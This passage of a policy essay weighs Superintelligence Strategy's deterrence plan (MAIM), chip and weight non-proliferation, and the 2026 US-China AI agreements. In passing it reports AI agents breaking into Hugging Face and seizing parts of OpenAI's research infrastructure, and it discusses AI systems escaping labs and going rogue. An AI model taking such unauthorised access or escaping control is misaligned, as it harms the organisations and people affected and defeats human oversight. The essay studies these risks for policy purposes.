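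If prevention fails, disease surveillance can reduce deaths. If cases double every four days, a health service that detects the outbreak 20 days sooner will face one thirty-second as many cases when it starts to respond. The Belfer Center finds that public health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. The US government's AI Action Plan and Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review both call for better biological defences, according to TIME.

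Early detection saves lives only if a government can act on it. In the Munich scenario, health authorities have counted 821 deaths when the outbreak is straining hospitals in 13 countries. The World Health Organization declares an emergency a few weeks later, when nearly 10,000 people have died, and a vaccine takes just over a year. Almost all of the 60 million deaths come after the authorities know about the disease. Better surveillance would have given them a few more weeks, but faster vaccine production, stockpiles of protective equipment and spare hospital capacity could have saved far more people.

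## Superintelligence Strategy and agreements between states

A pandemic started by a small group would kill people in both Washington and Beijing, and an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in one country could do damage in both. Rival governments therefore have some reason to cooperate against these threats even while they compete in other areas. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to address rival states, terrorists and loss of control in one plan. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran a company that supplied data to AI developers and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

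*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three simpler approaches. Leaving developers alone would do nothing about terrorists or loss of control. A voluntary moratorium would probably collapse, because nobody could be sure that others were keeping to it. An American crash programme to be first to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would alarm China and encourage haste, which makes losing control more likely.

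Superintelligence Strategy proposes a plan with three parts. Deterrence would discourage any government from racing to superintelligence. Non-proliferation would keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models (the trained parameters) away from terrorists. Competitiveness would mean strengthening the country's economy and armed forces through AI, for example by making more chips and drones at home in case a war over Taiwan cut off the supply. The third part is the least controversial, but it conflicts with the first because a country with more chips is also better able to race.

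### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The deterrence part is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could attack the other and survive. Under MAIM, a government that made an aggressive bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The argument has five steps:

1. A government that builds superintelligence will either control it or lose control of it, and both outcomes endanger its rivals.
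2. Rivals can see a dangerous project coming.
3. They can disable it before it succeeds.
4. They are willing to do so, and the government behind the project knows this.
5. That government therefore expects to gain nothing by racing, and it holds back.

The first step lets one policy address both rivalry and loss of control. MAIM threatens the government whose project might produce a rogue AI, and that government has data centres, power stations and much else to lose. The AI itself may have nothing to lose, so the threat is useful only before a system escapes.

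Leaders seem to believe half of this step. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article by Frudd (2026), reports that Donald Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The other half has had less influence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang wrote the same month that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. If governments agreed with him, they would see nothing to gain from winning and would hardly need a threat of sabotage to stop them racing.

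The advantage also might not be decisive. If superintelligence took years to produce better weapons and factories, rivals could use that time to catch up and would have less reason to risk a war.

### Whether rivals could see and stop a project in time

A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a system that will do its own AI research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it had access to all the servers involved. This supports the criticism, because a foreign intelligence service would have much less information than OpenAI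 had.

A leading AI project is difficult to hide completely, which supports the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Such a project needs enormous amounts of electricity and many skilled employees, some of whom a spy agency might recruit. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that governments distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that an ordinary data centre does not look like a threat. But rivals would have to agree on where to draw the line, and it would have to depend on what a system can do, which is the hardest thing to observe from outside.

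Speed could matter as much as secrecy. Suppose the dangerous phase of a project lasts 12 months. If a rival needs five months to notice the project and four more to choose and prepare a response, it has three months left for sabotage. If AI systems speed up the research and shorten the phase to six months, the project succeeds before the rival is ready.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious measures for sabotaging a rival's AI project. A government could begin with espionage and then secretly tamper with the rival's training process. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think defence would be difficult because putting data centres deep underground would cost far more and add years to construction.

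"Superintelligence Strategy" is probably right that a determined state could damage a large project, but the damage may only delay it. The developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. A rival might have to repeat the attack every year, each time against better defences.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

A government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence might fear subjugation or a threat to all humanity. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. MAIM relies on the same fear, and a strike on a data centre is an attack on another country's territory, whatever the reason for it.

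Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the danger exists with or without their proposal. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the argument for general readers, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse to act into deterrence.

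This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM created the danger, but it is less convincing against the objection that announcing a policy of sabotage makes things worse. A government that has publicly promised to strike has to do so or lose credibility, even if it would rather wait for better evidence.

Secret sabotage could also cause an unintended crisis. Training runs fail for many reasons, and a developer that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary fault. In July, OpenAI's agents took over parts of the company's own research infrastructure. If another developer had suffered the same incident and not found the cause, its government might well have suspected a foreign attack.

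Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures that would reduce some of these risks. They want governments to clarify the escalation ladder, develop cyberattacks that can disable a project without killing anyone, and build data centres far from cities. Remote data centres would make a strike less deadly and therefore less likely to start a war, but this might also make leaders more willing to order one.

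### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls MAIM a poor analogy because it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The critique argues that uncertainty about sabotage makes miscalculation more likely.

A simple model can test this claim. Let *V* be what a government expects to gain from a successful race, *L* what it would lose if a rival retaliated or sabotaged the project, and *s* the chance that this happens in time. Racing is a bad bet if *s* × *L* is larger than (1 − *s*) × *V*. The chance of sabotage therefore has to satisfy:

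**s > V ÷ (V + L)**

| Invented case | V | L | Chance of a response needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI project, rivals sabotage only the project | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Same, but the prize looks ten times larger | 1,000 | 25 | 98% |
| Same large prize, but rivals also threaten other targets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Nuclear attack, victim destroys the attacker | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Judging by the model, the critique seems to go too far. If sabotage is likely enough, both sides do best by holding back, which is a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium is much more fragile than the nuclear one. In the last row, a 1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter an attack, whereas sabotage of an AI project has to be nearly certain to deter a state if the prize looks large enough. A rival could make up for this by threatening more than the project, as in the third row, but that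 brings back the risk of war.

The model also overstates how well MAIM would deter governments from racing, because it assumes that a government loses nothing by holding back. If a government expected its rival to race regardless, it would see restraint as more dangerous, and sabotage would have to be even more certain to deter it.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), describes the response under MAIM as preventive sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas preventive sabotage has to come before the rival has done any harm, based on a forecast of what its project will achieve. Leaders would find such a strike harder to justify to allies, and the rival could more easily call it unprovoked aggression.

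MAIM may still describe how governments would behave in an emergency, but it seems much less reliable for preventing one, because steps two and three depend on intelligence and sabotage both working at short notice.

### Keeping chips and weights from terrorists

Non-proliferation is the part of the plan aimed at extremist groups. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to the uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. Governments would license chip exports, record where the chips are and inspect them. Security features built into a chip could confirm its location and disable it if somebody smuggled it. Developers would also protect model weights from theft, because a thief would get the finished system without paying to train it. Safeguards would stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help from AI systems.

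The comparison with uranium is seriously flawed because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year. If a dangerous AI agent needed 64 controlled chips today and that number halved every eight months, it would need one after four years. A terrorist group could hide one chip far more easily than 64, and by then the group might not need a controlled chip at all.

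Chip controls would still limit how many copies a group could run and whether it could train a better model of its own. They might also give governments those four years to improve their defences. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on two other layers, which partly answer the objection because a group with the right hardware still needs the weights.

But nobody has to steal weights that a developer has published. Kimi K3, for example, did fairly well in a simulated cyberattack days before its release as an open-weight model. Chip and weight security therefore cannot keep a model that capable from terrorists. It could protect only more capable systems that developers keep private, and only until an open-weight model matches them.

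In practice, American chip policy is mostly about China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department added limits that cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought the country was probably many years behind.

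If China succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to track the world's advanced chips alone. A register that covered only American designs would be of little use against a group that could buy Chinese ones. Keeping chips from terrorists may therefore require China's help, which the controls aimed at China make harder to get.

### What the agreements of 2026 require

The two governments had tried talking about AI before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, before the leaders' statement that year on human control of nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed, mainly because of how it was staffed.

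In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said at the time that the dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026). In early September officials were still preparing for the first talks, according to Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026).

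The leaders announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's statement, and the two are almost identical except that one calls the technology SI and the other AI. The two governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and the Greek outlet InfoCom noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share.

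Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules making their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The United States lacks the national reporting rules Triolo described, since only a few states require companies to report incidents.

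The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

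Bessent announced one result on television, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that a human should be involved before any "major military operation". The first promise would cover each decision by an autonomous cyber agent, while the second might allow an agent to choose its own targets once an officer had approved the operation. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included either promise. Even the stricter one would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because humans made every decision there.

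The White House Accord of 29 September is an agreement with companies, not with another state. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to adopt internal controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. Six days earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had briefed the UN Security Council, according to another Associated Press article from that month. The briefing created no obligations, and although the Council can pass binding resolutions, the United States and China can each veto them.

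| Arrangement in 2026 | What it asks for | What makes anyone comply |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, September | Exchanges of views on risks and benefits | Nothing beyond the leaders' interest in continuing |
| US-China incident channel, September | A way of contacting the other side | Nothing, until the two sides agree on what to report |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Nothing, and there is no public text |
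| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee at six companies | Reputation and pressure from the White House |
| UN Security Council briefing, September | Nothing | Not applicable |

None of these arrangements limits how capable a model anyone may build or requires a country to let outsiders inspect a project, so they provide almost nothing that MAIM needs. If the incident channel works, it could still help by keeping one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

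### Whether a common danger brings rivals together

Rival states can cooperate against threats from third parties. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while aiming missiles at each other, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Rival states have a similar shared interest with AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biology. Bessent gave a similar aim in May. Players in RAND's exercise also wanted to work with China once they knew that a rogue AI was attacking everyone.

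Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value. Their model is an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, however, because China cancelled them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue suspended in the same way would be unavailable when relations were at their worst and a mistake would be most dangerous.

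The argument that rivalry will block cooperation rests largely on what the US and Chinese governments say and do. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and described Chinese models as dangerous. Beijing objected to the chip rules of 16 November, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures about three days before the leaders met. Trump called existential fears about AI a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Both sides have since softened their tone.

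Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States and China may not be able to achieve much more than September's limited results. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this view, either government will slow down only for a danger it considers worse than losing the race, and so far neither seems to think it faces one.

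Both cases are partly right because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Helping to stop a terrorist from making a virus doesn't require either country to give up its lead in AI, so progress there is fairly plausible. Reporting a loss of control is harder because it means admitting a failure and revealing something about what the system could do. Accepting help could also mean letting a rival's experts into the data centre.

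MAIM would make such reports even less likely. Under its first step, a rival's loss of control over a powerful system is a reason to attack the project. A government that reported a loss of control through the incident channel would therefore give its rival a justification for a strike and some indication of where to strike. If governments want both deterrence and honest warnings, they will probably need to promise not to attack a project whose owner has reported the problem and is shutting the project down. The other side would need a way to verify the shutdown, and nothing the two governments have announced so far provides one.
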